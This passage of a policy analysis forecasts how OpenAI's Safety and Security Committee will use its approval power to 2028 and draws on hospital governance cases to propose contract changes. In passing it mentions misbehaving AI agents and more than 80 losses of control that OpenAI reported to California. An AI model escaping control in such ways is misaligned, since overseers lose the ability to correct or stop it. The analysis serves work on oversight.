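The percentages below are rough judgements. Unless the table gives another date, each prediction runs to the end of 2028.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will treat at least one major decision about training, internal use or a government contract as outside the committee's approval right | 70 percent | The approval contract covers all three, and dated records show the committee ruling on such decisions throughout the period |
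| In the next serious incident, staff will decide whether to carry on before the committee hears about it | 75 percent | Dated records show that the committee received a report before that decision |
| The committee will formally delay at least one more model | 80 percent | Sworn testimony or an official report states that it ordered no further delay |
| The committee will not halt a major release over management's recorded objection | 75 percent | Minutes, testimony or a public statement show that it did |
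| The next government lawsuit over OpenAI's safety will not rest mainly on a decision or objection by the committee | 90 percent | A regulator sues to enforce a committee order, or uses the committee's written objection as its main evidence |
| The power to halt releases will survive a share listing on paper | 85 percent | The listing documents remove it or give the PBC's board the final decision |
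| Within two years of a listing, OpenAI will weaken a supporting term, such as the committee's scope or voting rule | 50 percent | The terms are public and unchanged two years after the listing |

The prediction about scope is based on Asheville and Rochester, where HCA interpreted its obligations in the way that left it the most freedom. OpenAI already has a narrower safety policy where the law can punish a breach. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules, and breaking it can bring penalties in California. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework largely covers models released to outsiders, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use. The approval contract could contain a similar gap. Confidence in the prediction is limited because the contract is secret and the committee's chair has described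 the committee's remit broadly.

The prediction about information is based on CharterCARE, although Prospect seems to have withheld records deliberately, while OpenAI's staff may just not recognise what matters. Failing to recognise what mattered was probably the problem with the warning in June 2026. OpenAI has since promised to get better at identifying and disclosing misbehaving agents, which lowers the estimate a little. But the state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of "the full universe of incidents" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), and a part-time committee may not do better than investigators with subpoenas.

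Redlands shows that directors with divided loyalties will sometimes block an expansion, and Kolter's testimony shows that the SSC has already asked for delays. But the original CharterCARE directors kept their seats for years without getting the parent's accounts. Most SSC members are still PBC directors. The rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission removes their legal excuse for putting investors first, but they would still have to face colleagues whose product they had stopped. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Tyler Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, thought the members might need "a lot of intestinal fortitude". The most likely outcome of a serious disagreement is a delay that both sides can describe as management's own decision.

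Regulators bypassed the local body in North Carolina, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, and CareFirst's biggest disputes went to insurance commissioners and the courts. Regulators are already doing the same with OpenAI. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman under a consumer protection law, alleging that they put speed to market ahead of users' safety. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. California's November suit doesn't rely on the memorandum, although the state's attorney general had obtained a clause in it requiring OpenAI to help provide "timely information about its operations".

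Hospital bodies tended to lose power during new transactions. The St. Francis board lost its right to approve the compliance report when the hospital changed hands again, and Prospect bought out the CharterCARE seats while it was seeking approval for a change of ownership. An OpenAI share listing would be another such transaction. Abolishing the safety committee's main power would be conspicuous and might bring the attorneys general back, so a smaller change is more likely. The estimate for a smaller change is only 50 percent because OpenAI may not want another dispute. Ten state attorneys general have already asked federal securities regulators to look into Altman's business dealings before the listing.

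### Contract changes the hospital cases support

California can't rewrite the memorandum alone, and its bargaining power will probably be greatest before the listing. The Foundation also has influence, because it must approve in writing some steps that a listing might involve, such as giving new classes of stock a vote on directors.

The change with the strongest support is to let the committee decide whether something is a safety and security issue. The Boston archdiocese had an even stronger version of this power, and HCA's advisory boards lacked it. The PBC could go to court if it thought the committee had overreached. The drawback is that the PBC could not be sure in advance which decisions needed approval. A written list would help, and could include external releases, the largest training runs, internal use of high-risk models and restarting tests after an incident.

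The PBC should need recorded approval for decisions on the list, as HCA did at Mission. This stops a tied or absent committee from approving a launch by default. But two unreachable members could then hold up a product. The contract would therefore need short deadlines and substitutes, and members would have to be available more often than company directors usually are.

The committee also needs incident reports that don't pass through the PBC's board, and employees need a protected way to reach it. The number of reports makes this difficult, since spending an hour on each of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California would take at least two full working weeks. Hospital boards spent 58 percent of their meeting time on reports and 29 percent on active discussion of strategy, according to the Governance Institute's *Advancing Governance for a New Future of Healthcare*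 (2021).

That is the main argument for giving the committee its own staff, lawyer and fixed budget. A dozen people would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little. The bigger drawbacks are duplicated work, more people with access to secrets, and probably more arguments with the company's own safety teams. But without a budget set in advance, the committee could end up like the CharterCARE directors, who had to look for someone to pay their lawyer once the dispute had begun.

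The committee's membership would be easy to change. If it still has five members, replacing one of the three who also sit on the PBC's board with a director who serves only the Foundation would give Foundation-only directors a majority. The committee would lose some knowledge of the business, and OpenAI's worry about divided boards would become more realistic.

The attorneys general should also be able to enforce the approval contract directly against the PBC, as North Carolina can enforce Mission's contract in Dogwood's name. North Carolina must first give Dogwood 40 days to act. That is too long for a model launch, so California and Delaware would need a period of days or hours. They should also be told of every formal order to delay or halt. The committee might then make informal requests to avoid involving the states, and stop using its formal powers.

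OpenAI should have to get the attorneys general's consent before reducing the committee's authority, or at least give them the 21 days' notice that California already gets before OpenAI moves its headquarters. A notice period would be very little burden on OpenAI. A consent requirement would protect the committee better, but rules written for the models of 2027 could be a poor fit for those of 2030, and two state offices would then have to agree to every correction.
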